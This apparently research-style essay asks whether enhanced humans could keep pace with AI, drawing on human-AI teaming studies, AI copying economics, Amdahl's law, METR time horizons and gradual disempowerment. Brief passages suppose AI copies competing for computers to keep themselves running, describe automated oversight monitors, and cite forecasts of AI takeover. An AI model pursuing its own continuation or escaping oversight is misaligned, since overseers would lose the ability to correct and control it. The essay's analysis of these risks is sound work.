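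Yudkowsky and Soares add that half-understood formats might give AI researchers useful ideas before anyone finished the implant. Even if people learned to download experience and run ten computers at once by thought, an AI system might do the same with a million computers, ten thousand times faster.

Jiang points out that a pianist's skill depends on her own hands, muscles and hearing as well as her brain, so copying her brain activity into someone else would not be enough to transfer it. The learner would still have to practise, though stimulation might speed this up. He leaves open whether an implant could write facts or abstract concepts into the brain, which would matter more to a researcher than physical skills.

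### More connections, and links between brains

Benson-Tilsen is more interested in helping people think than in helping them communicate. He estimates that current implants make fewer than 10,000 connections and that a major effect on problem-solving would probably need more than a million. A million is about 4,000 times the speech implant's 256 electrodes. Inserting more electrodes would also do damage, because current ones kill more neurons than they record from. Synapses also carry signals backward, which may be important for learning, and electrodes don't reproduce this.

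Even a million connections to a computer might achieve little, because nobody knows how to write a program whose output would be useful to a brain in the middle of a thought. Benson-Tilsen prefers linking brain tissue to other brain tissue, which would avoid this problem. One version would join distant areas of the same brain. Another would join two people, and might need only about a hundredth as many connections, so surgeons could try it sooner. A third would connect a person to neurons grown in a laboratory. This could in principle add far more tissue than a skull can hold, if anyone learned to grow tissue capable of useful thinking.

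He thinks two connected people would communicate faster and might share thoughts they couldn't put into words, but he doubts this would clearly make them much better at philosophical problems. Connecting brains would at least address the right limit, since it would add to the thinking itself.

### What the human adds

Even if the link worked perfectly, the person would need to contribute something the machine lacked. Musk suggests that this could be purpose. He describes the primitive parts of the brain as supplying desires that the smarter cortex works to satisfy, and thinks AI could become a further layer that serves both.

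But people may not need a fast connection to give an AI system its purpose. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* argues that an advanced AI system that was trying to help would understand people very well from speech alone, and that it would be unwise to give a system that wasn't trying to help access to anyone's brain. On this view, a link would help a system learn what people want but wouldn't solve the alignment problem, which is making the system care. The commenter also expects that enhanced people could keep up with advanced AI for no more than a few weeks or months. As the artificial part improved and the brain stayed the same, the combination would effectively become an AI system.

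Such partnerships have some history in chess. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, world champion Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005 two amateurs using three computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. In his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov wrote that their method of working with the machines had mattered more than chess skill or computing power.

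That advantage didn't last, because as engines improved, human partners had fewer mistakes to correct. Correspondence players are allowed to use engines, and nearly all their top-level games now end in draws, which leaves a person little room to help. Another commenter on the forum post expects the same sequence in other fields: people outperform AI, then people with AI outperform AI alone, and finally AI does better without them. Chess may exaggerate how completely this happens, because the rules fix the goal and an engine doesn't need a person to specify it.

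The largest body of evidence from other tasks is a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). It combined 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations did better than people alone, but on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to fall short when the task was to make a decision, and did better when it was to create something. Combining helped when the people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to keep pace with superhuman AI by working alongside it.

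The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they involved much weaker systems than today's. Few participants had practised working with the systems. The experiments also measured performance rather than safety, and a person who slightly lowers a system's accuracy might still be worth keeping involved if she can stop it from doing something disastrous.

Later medical studies found similar problems with chatbots. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. Andrew Bean and colleagues, in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), tested 1,298 members of the public on medical scenarios. The chatbots alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in under 35%, no better than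 people using other sources of their choice. Some users left out details that the chatbot needed, and a faster link might have helped them. Others chose a wrong answer even though the chatbot had shown them the right one.

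## Copying, speed and parallel work

An enhanced researcher would still be one person working on one problem at a time. An AI model is a large file of numbers that its owner can run on as many computers as they can pay for. This gives AI several advantages, and people have only a slow or expensive substitute for most of them.

### What software can do

In his 2009 essay *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that a new copy of a machine mind could start with everything its predecessors had learned. A human clone would share an expert's genes but none of her knowledge. Raising and training a second expert takes at least twenty years. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that a middle-income couple would spend $233,610 raising a child born in 2015 to the age of 17, before university. Genetic enhancement wouldn't shorten the time needed, and every new generation would have to learn the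 subject again.

The same software also runs faster on better hardware. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in early 2025 that its models wrote 20 to 22 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for each user. The chip company Cerebras had already run a large model from Meta at 969 tokens per second on specialised chips. The closest a person can come to this is working longer hours, which at best doubles her output. Bostrom adds, in his list of digital advantages on AI Impacts, that brains tire after a few hours of work and start to decay after a few decades.

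An organisation that wants thousands of people to work at once must hire them, explain the task and get them to cooperate. Bostrom expects a "copy clan", a group of near-identical programs with a common goal, to avoid much of this trouble. The copies would have no reason to conflict if their goal were to get a theorem proved, but they might compete for the same computers if each one's goal were to keep itself running.

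Bostrom also imagines a billion copies pooling their memories every hour, so that each knows what all the others have just learned. Instead, companies today generally gather records of what many copies did, train a new version on them and then replace every copy at once. Between versions, agents can leave notes for one another. People share what they know by teaching and writing, and each student or reader has to learn it individually.

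Developers can pause an AI system and restore it to a saved state, which has hardly any human equivalent. Millidge counted this among the reasons AI might be easier to align than enhanced people. The ability is useful in ordinary research too, because a developer can save a system halfway through a task and run it again from that point with one thing changed. Pausing a model also frees its hardware for other work. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August 2026, the computing power allocated to one kind of training for them fell by 59% in a week, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

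### From one training run to many copies

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the machines that trained it can afterwards run a great many. For a model with *N* parameters (the numbers in the file), training takes about 6*N* operations per token of data. Reading or writing a token later takes about 2*N*, because the model no longer has to work out how to adjust its parameters. The computing power that trained a model on *D* tokens could therefore process 3*D* tokens afterwards. If training took *T* seconds and each copy handles *r* tokens per second, then:

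number of copies = 3*D* ÷ (*T* × *r*)

The size of the model cancels out. A bigger model needs more hardware to run, but it also needed more hardware to train.

DeepSeek is one of the few companies to have published the figures the formula needs. It trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 chips for about 54 days. At 21 tokens per second for each copy, the formula gives roughly 450,000 copies. The company's records of its public service imply fewer. Over one day in February 2025, an average of about 1,800 chips of the same type generated 168 billion tokens, or the output of some 93,000 copies writing at once. This figure is lower mainly because the service also had to process users' text, and because chips work less efficiently when they generate one token at a time.

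So the hardware that trained V3 could run about 100,000 copies, each writing around six times as fast as people talk. The number would be lower for agents that work through long documents, because they need more computing power per token than the formula allows for. The leading companies now have much larger clusters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that by about 2027 the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. His estimate was for systems that did not yet exist.

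### Two million hours against 263 million

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that around 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time, according to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives the figure as over 30,000. Suppose the number stayed at 30,000 for a year, and compare it with 1,000 enhanced researchers who each work 2,000 hours:

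- Enhanced researchers: 1,000 × 2,000 = 2 million hours
- Agents: 30,000 × 24 × 365 ≈ 263 million hours
- Break-even: 263 million ÷ 2 million ≈ 131

The two groups would produce the same amount only if an enhanced researcher did as much in one hour as an agent does in about 131 hours.

The sum wrongly treats all agent hours as equally useful. OpenAI found that people had to intervene at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. Agents may also duplicate one another's work, since copies of one model given the same instructions will often try the same idea. If nine in ten agent hours were wasted for either reason, the break-even figure would fall to about 13.

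It is also unclear what counts as an agent hour. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Anthropic's 30,000 agents, running day and night, would work 90,000 such workdays a day. At OpenAI's ratio, Anthropic would need a research staff of about 29,000, almost certainly far more than it has. Anthropic may use agents much more heavily than OpenAI, but some of its 30,000 may also spend much of their time waiting.

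The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that allows a rough comparison of agent hours with human hours. In April 2026, Anthropic had nine agents work in parallel on an AI safety research problem. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings through a forum. After 800 agent hours in total, they had closed 97% of the gap between a poor result and the best possible one. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week.

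If the two human researchers worked 40 hours each, they closed about 0.29 percentage points of the gap per hour and the agents about 0.12, so a human hour was worth roughly 2.4 agent hours. Enhanced researchers would have to be about 55 times as productive as these two for an hour of their work to be worth 131 agent hours. But this was a single problem with a numerical score, which lets agents see immediately whether an idea has worked. Open-ended research rarely provides such feedback, so a human hour could be worth far more agent hours there.

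The agents' computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. At that price, 263 million hours would cost $5.9 billion, enough to pay each of the 1,000 enhanced researchers $5.9 million a year. Companies can copy a model almost for free, but they still have to pay to run the copies. How quickly each group can grow may matter more. Anthropic could double its number of agents as soon as it had the hardware, whereas the next thousand enhanced researchers would be twenty years away.

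The same arithmetic applies to oversight. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August. If 1,000 enhanced overseers split a billion of these decisions over a month of ordinary working hours, each would have to judge about 6,000 an hour, or more than one a second. Anthropic instead uses an automated monitor, which flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people receive around 50 of the most serious. Greater intelligence would help people review those 50, but it would do little for the rest unless it also helped them build a better monitor.

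### Amdahl's law

The main objection to all this is that research consists of more than thinking. Somebody has to run the experiment, manufacture the part or wait for the patients to recover, and extra copies of a researcher don't make cells grow faster. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar point about machines with many processors, and people now apply his law to work of any kind. If a share *f* of a job can't be sped up and the rest goes *s* times faster, then the whole job speeds up by:

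1 ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*) ÷ *s*)

As *s* grows without limit, this approaches 1/*f*. If 10% of research can't be sped up, even infinitely fast thinkers could make research overall only ten times faster.

| Share that can't be sped up | Rest 2 times faster | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

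Enhanced people could keep pace with AI more easily in work that involves waiting for experiments, because faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait. Suppose enhancement doubles the speed of a group's thinking and AI multiplies it by 100. The AI then thinks 50 times as fast as the enhanced group. But if half of the group's original working time was spent waiting for experiments, the AI finishes only about 1.5 times as fast.

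The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic now that Claude writes most of the code. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and thinks computing power may also become a tighter limit. METR's assessment of Anthropic found a large gap between how much faster staff felt they worked and how much faster the models improved. Staff using the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive, while benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

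If Amdahl's law explained that whole gap, about 48% of the work would have stayed at its old speed. But the figure of 12 is probably too high. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that it came from informal Slack polls, and that METR considered the answers very weak evidence because people put little effort into them. Some of the gain may also be too recent to show up in finished models.

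Researchers disagree about how much AI progress would speed up if they worked faster. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that progress would double if researchers worked about 5 times faster. Anthropic's own estimate implied that they would have to work about 40 times faster. Under Amdahl's law, the first figure corresponds to a fixed share of 38% and the second to 49%, so the two positions are closer than they look. As the fixed share approaches 50%, a small increase in it greatly raises the speed needed to double progress, and at 50% no finite speed would be enough.

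Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this made researchers more than twice as productive, even when other work holds them back, provided the code is no worse or wordier than before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

The objection's weak point is its assumption that *f* stays fixed. A researcher who can think for a subjective month between experiments may choose better ones and so need fewer. She may also replace a slow test with a simulation or combine ten tests into one. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, although it changed its mind several times during the assessment and isn't confident. When human review is the bottleneck, a company under competitive pressure can also hand the review to AI, which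 would speed up the work but weaken oversight.

*f* also differs between fields. It is large in drug development, where trials take years, and small in mathematics, where a proof needs little besides thought. If AI systems become good at any part of alignment that resembles mathematics or philosophy, enhanced humans will therefore have little protection from the AI systems' greater speed in that work.

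### How much more agents add

Amdahl's law optimistically assumes that people can divide the rest of the work perfectly. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. Extra speed helps with any kind of thinking, including tasks that can't be split into parts, where extra copies don't help.

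The history of science suggests that adding researchers brings steeply diminishing returns. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping computer chips improving at their usual rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A commenter on the reading group's guide says he counted significant advances from 1800 to 2000 and found that the total hardly depended on the number of scientists, because a field can pay attention to only so many papers.

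Another commenter, who worked on graphene, thinks the problems themselves became harder. The first graphene experiments were simple enough for many laboratories to do, and one of those experiments led to a Nobel Prize. A few years later, a publishable result required a stack of several perfect layers, each hard to make. He also doubts that science would progress as fast if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. AI copies that could read everything would largely escape the limit on attention, but harder problems would slow them down as they do people.

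More direct evidence comes from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024), which tested one model repeatedly on a set of real programming problems. The model solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% at least once in 250 attempts, so 250 times as many attempts solved about 3.5 times as many problems. Even this gain depended on automatic tests to recognise correct answers. Without such tests, the usual ways of picking the best answer stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

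Letting agents talk to one another helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Models have improved since then, but a chain of dependent steps would be hard for any team to divide up.

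Copies also share the same errors. If a model has misunderstood something, asking a thousand copies will mostly produce the same mistake a thousand times. Statisticians express this through the correlation ρ between the errors of any two judges. The average of *n* such judges is as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

However many copies are run, they are worth at most 1/ρ independent opinions, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. A million copies are worth at most ten independent opinions at a correlation of 0.1, and at most two at 0.5. People trained in the same schools share errors too, but a thousand researchers with different histories should share fewer than a thousand copies of one model do. A small, varied group of people can therefore add something to the checking of work that more copies of the same system can't.

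### Whole brain emulation

Almost every advantage described so far comes from being software, so an emulated person would have most of them. Carlsmith notes that a biologically enhanced person would not. A thousand emulated researchers running at ten times human speed, but otherwise keeping ordinary hours, would do 20 million hours of work in a calendar year. The break-even figure against Anthropic's agents would fall from 131 to 13. A trusted overseer could also be copied a thousand times, though the copies would share her blind spots.

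Emulations would lack some advantages. Bostrom notes that the first ones would be unable to exchange memories, because each brain stores them in its own way. A faithful emulation might also still need sleep. Pausing, altering or deleting an emulation would mean doing so to a person, so a decent society would not treat these as routine operations.

Emulation would also take far more computing power than AI of similar ability. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was for matching what the brain can do with any software that works, which is easier than reproducing how a particular brain does it. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), estimated that an emulation would need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s if it modelled spiking neurons, and 10²² if it had to include the detailed electrical behaviour of each cell. On the lower figure, the thousand fast researchers would need 10²²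 FLOP/s in total, or nearly 6,000 Frontier supercomputers.

The research has so far reached only insects and small pieces of mammal brain. In 2024 Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a computer model in which every neuron follows the same simple rule. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons make a fly start to feed. The result was impressive for such a crude model, but it covered only a few simple behaviours, and the model doesn't learn.

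A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's. Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, which contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses and produced 1.4 petabytes of images. A whole brain is more than a million times larger, so scanning it in the same detail would produce over a billion terabytes. Even a perfect map would leave out much of what an emulation needs, such as how strongly each synapse acts and how it changes with experience. The long gap between mapping the worm *C. elegans* and simulating it shows how much these missing details can matter.

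In his 2009 essay, Bostrom thought that copying the brain was the more certain route to machine intelligence, because researchers could proceed piece by piece, but that a less biological approach might well arrive sooner. So far that approach is well ahead, so Carlsmith suggests that a strategy based on emulation might require a long pause in AI development. He also raises the possibility of using a narrow "scientist AI" to develop emulation. People would then have to oversee that system before they had any emulations to help them.

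## Whether enhancement only delays human irrelevance

AI systems keep improving, while an enhanced person would mostly keep the abilities that her enhancement gave her. Critics conclude that enhancement could at best postpone human irrelevance. Their argument has four steps:

1. Enhancement raises a person's ability once, by a roughly fixed amount.
2. AI systems go on improving.
3. No limit on AI is low enough to keep it below the enhanced person's level.
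4. So AI overtakes her too, and people stop mattering a little later than they otherwise would have.

Bostrom supports the third step. He wrote in The Conversation that the limits of information processing in machines far exceed those of a biological cortex, however enhanced. If he is right, machines would eventually pull ahead, but that could take a long time. Yudkowsky and Soares are more concerned with whether enhanced humans or superhuman AI would come first. On If Anyone Builds It, they accept that somebody could in principle build a cyborg horse as fast as the fastest racing car. But they argue that nobody would have one before racing cars existed, even if engineers had started two to twenty years before the first mass-market car. The commenter on *We have to Upgrade* gave enhanced people only "a few weeks or months".

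### The length of the delay

Suppose AI's reach, meaning the difficulty of the work it can do, doubles every *d* months. If enhancement multiplies the difficulty of the work people can do by *k*, AI needs log₂(*k*) more doublings to catch up with them:

delay = *d* × log₂(*k*)

| Gain from enhancement (*k*) | Delay if AI's reach doubles every 4 months | Delay if it doubles every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
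| 1.5 times | 2 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | 13 months | 23 months |
| 100 times | 27 months | 47 months |
| 1,000 times | 40 months | 70 months |

These figures are an illustration rather than a forecast. Nobody knows what *k* would be for someone 7 standard deviations above the mean, because IQ scores only rank people. But the formula shows why large gains add so little time. At four months per doubling, raising the gain from tenfold to hundredfold adds another 13 months. A delay of twenty years would require 60 doublings, or a gain of about a billion billion. The commenter's "few weeks or months" corresponds to a gain of less than twofold, which is at least a plausible guess for a brain–computer interface.

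### How fast AI's reach doubles

The usual evidence for *d* is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR times people on a set of software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

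*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts the time horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about four minutes. GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR's original data showed the horizon doubling about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. More recent estimates are faster, with Newsroom America giving a doubling time of four months for the chart before its November 2026 update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that, in the update, the horizon has reached about a work week and doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

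The recent horizons are much less certain than these figures suggest. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the central figure literally. The set contained few very long tasks, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that were supposed to take eight hours or more, using estimates for the rest. METR's note on modelling assumptions (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the analysis reduced recent horizons by up to 20%. In April, Lee thought the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. The November update includes much longer tasks, which should help, but the human times for these are also estimates.

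The formula depends only on the doubling time, which is more robust than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individuals would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which would change the 13-month delay by at most about a month. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, METR's figures would understate how long an ordinary professional takes on the long tasks, and AI's time horizon might be doubling even faster.

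Task length may also not be a good measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of length. This gives the formula some support for longer tasks, but it doesn't make length a good measure of what people can do. A person can work on a problem for a year and still fail because it is too hard for her.

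The doubling time also depends on how reliable the AI has to be. OpenAI reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon (the task length at which the agents succeed half the time) that grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16, a rate that would double it every 19 months.

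A curve fitted to two points is very rough, and the 80% figures extend it to tasks far shorter than those in OpenAI's two groups. But it helps to explain why Naam, who uses an 80% standard, sees much slower progress in the same company's data than METR's chart would imply. He puts the horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for badly specified tasks, and at about nine minutes at Google. If the doubling time *d* were 19 months, a tenfold gain would give enhanced people more than five extra years. They would therefore stay ahead longest in work where mistakes have serious consequences.

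Enhanced humans might also stay ahead longer in work that calls for judgement. Recent gains in coding and mathematics owe much to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and a computer checks its answers. According to Newsroom America, this is harder when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Kinniment and colleagues found models weaker on such tasks, but one round of results can't show how quickly the models are improving.

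### When enhancement would arrive

The formula assumes that enhanced people already exist when AI overtakes everyone else. If they arrive *m* months later, they need a gain of more than 2^(*m*/*d*) to have any lead. At four months per doubling, people who arrived five years late would need a gain of about 33,000 times.

Beren Millidge estimates that genetic enhancement is 15 to 30 years from wide deployment. Biologists can make eggs and sperm from other cells in mice but not yet in humans, and he knows of no animal that has developed from fertilisation to birth in an artificial womb. Making many reliable edits to one genome is still very difficult. The children would then need at least 20 years to grow up before they contributed much, and more years to solve the problems people wanted their help with. He estimates a total of at least 40 to 50 years, whereas a ten-year forecast in AI now counts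 as long.

Millidge is considering mass production. At a guess of $100,000 per child, a trillion dollars would pay for ten million enhanced people a year. Producing only a few hundred enhanced researchers would not require artificial wombs, so the first might be born much sooner than his estimate implies, though they would take just as long to grow up.

Methods that enhance adults would save those 20 years, though probably for a smaller gain. *We have to Upgrade*, whose main interest is brain–computer interfaces, guesses that they would take about 15 years to develop. Commenters on the post are more pessimistic. One, who left a neuroscience PhD, came to expect 50 to 75 years, partly because academic institutions obstructed research that went beyond treating disease. Another sees almost no chance of success within 15 years, because even a method that already worked in chimpanzees might take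 that long to adapt and test for humans.

Even 15 years is 45 doublings at the recent rate. Nobody should expect the trend to continue that long, but AI could overtake people well before then. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superintelligence that fully automates AI research by the end of 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. If forecasts like these are right, enhancement will arrive too late unless somebody stops or greatly slows AI development.

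They could be wrong. Mowshowitz also criticises plans that fail if AI takes longer than expected, and Millidge thinks an AI "fizzle" would leave decades of biotechnology as the alternative. Working on enhancement now would be most useful for keeping pace if AI progress is slow.

### Slower AI and faster biology

AI progress could speed up or slow down. A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* (2026), put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' spending on computing. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November still amounts to about tenfold growth a year. If the old seven-month doubling time did return, a tenfold gain from enhancement would delay human irrelevance by nearly two years.

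Progress could also keep accelerating, as it has at Anthropic. METR estimated that benchmark scores there were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He defended the redactions, saying the details could show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

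Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. A hundredfold gain from enhancement would then delay irrelevance by 20 months, instead of 27 at a constant four-month doubling time. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months in total, so no gain, however large, could delay it longer than that. Physical limits would stop real progress before infinitely many doublings, but the calculation shows how little time a fixed advantage gains when growth accelerates.

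Slowing or halting AI development would extend the delay much more than any plausible gain from enhancement. A slowdown that doubled *d* would double the delay, and a halt would let enhanced people keep their lead until the halt ended. Dario Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown in 2026, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Waiting for enhanced children to grow up would require decades of restraint. The commenter who left neuroscience nevertheless thinks extending the time before people lose control is easier than speeding up enhancement research.

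AI might speed up that research. In his 2024 essay, Amodei predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. A tenfold speed-up would shorten Millidge's 15 to 30 years of development to between 18 months and three years. Embryo enhancement would still take more than 21 years, because the children would not grow up any faster, but adult methods could arrive within a few years. Clinical trials would probably slow development, since researchers have to wait to see whether a treatment causes harm.

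An AI system that could speed up biology tenfold would already have overtaken people in much of the research that enhancement was meant to help them with. It would also have to be trustworthy enough to redesign human brains. Millidge adds that if neuroscientists fully understood the brain's algorithms, engineers could run them directly on computers. He concludes that enhancement makes sense in only a narrow range of futures, because most of the advances it needs would also help build AI.

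Enhanced people could perhaps improve enhancement itself, so that their gains compounded too. But if a generation takes 20 years, each would have to be a billion billion times more capable than the last to match AI that doubles in capability every four months. Adults who could upgrade themselves every five years would still need a gain of about 33,000 times each time. Some of the most capable people would presumably work on AI instead of enhancement, because a new model can reach users within days. Bostrom raised this worry about enhancing people first. If they shortened AI's doubling time from four months to three, a tenfold gain would delay their irrelevance by 10 months rather than 13, and everyone else would fall behind sooner.

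### Wages after AI is better

Falling behind AI at every task would not necessarily put people out of work. According to the economic principle of comparative advantage, people and machines produce the most together when each does the work for which they give up the least other output. Suppose an AI system can design 100 experiments or check 10 in an hour, while a person can design one or check one. The AI is better at both, but it gives up ten designs for every check, while the person gives up only one, so it makes sense for the person to do the checking.

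This argument shows that a job exists, but not that it pays enough to live on. An hour of the person's checking saves six minutes of AI time. Computing in Anthropic's experiment with nine research agents cost $22.50 an hour, and at that rate her hour would be worth $2.25. If enhancement made her ten times as productive, it would be worth $22.50. If the cost of computing then halved every year, the value of her hour would fall back to $2.25 in a little over three years. The delay formula also applies to her wages if *d* is replaced by the time computing costs take to halve.

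The economist Noah Smith, more optimistic, argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that computing power will stay scarce, so its owners will use it where it is most valuable and leave other work to people. If demand pushed the price of computing power to $500 an hour in the example above, the person's hour of checking would be worth $50. Matthew Barnett argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that companies could add AI workers much faster than they could add the land, factories and other resources that make workers productive, which would lower the value of each additional worker, human or AI.

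Warnings that humans could become irrelevant often cite the example of horses. Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) reports that Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. Clark points out that all of them could have kept their jobs at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed. Unlike horses, people can own machines, collect pensions and vote, so low wages need not have the same consequences for them.

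### Decisions and power

People might also keep their jobs but lose influence over important decisions, probably at different times in different kinds of work. At OpenAI, agents working alone succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, but only 35% of attempts to launch them and 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that serve its models. The company still considers people central to its research. Yet when it asked researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount.

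*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives the most developed account of how people could lose power in this way. It argues that governments and markets have served people partly because they needed them. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, and a company has to attract workers and customers. If AI did most of the work, these reasons would weaken, even if no AI system disobeyed anyone. Changes in one institution could also reinforce changes in another. For example, companies that had grown rich from AI could use their money to influence the law.

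If people's power depends on being useful, keeping them useful for another 13 months would preserve it for about as long. But power also comes from political rights and ownership. Pensioners keep their votes and incomes after they stop working, and shareholders routinely employ managers who are better at business than they are. Laws that protected human ownership and political rights might therefore do more than enhancement to keep people in charge. However, pensioners live in societies that still depend on other people's work, and nobody knows how well their rights would survive if human work were no longer needed.

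People might also give up power deliberately. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz writes that more people, including some who oppose handing decisions to a superintelligence, now agree that there would be strong pressure to do so. He opposes it too, but thinks nobody has yet described a good alternative, even if the AI were fully aligned.

Enhancement could itself make most people less relevant. Millidge expects that a society with many enhanced people would soon depend on them for its intellectual and economic progress, and therefore on their decisions. Nearly everyone alive today would be too old for the genetic methods. Even if enhanced people kept pace with AI, the unenhanced majority would still have to rely on people whose abilities they could not match.

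## What very high intelligence adds in research

How long an enhanced researcher could stay ahead of AI depends on how much more she could do than her colleagues. Nobody has enhanced a researcher, so the evidence comes from psychologists and economists who have followed very able people for decades to see whether the ablest achieved the most.

### Ability and achievement within the top 1%

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) has tracked more than 5,000 talented Americans since the 1970s. Most of them took the SAT, a university entrance exam, by age 13. At 17, nearly all would have scored close to the maximum, which would have hidden the differences between them.

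Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, describe what became of over 2,300 participants, all of them in the top 1% for ability. Researchers divided them into quarters by their early SAT scores and compared their careers more than 25 years later. In the top quarter 13.2% held a patent, compared with 4.8% in the bottom quarter and about 1% of all American adults. The odds of holding one were therefore about three times as high in the top quarter:

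(0.132 ÷ 0.868) ÷ (0.048 ÷ 0.952) ≈ 3.0

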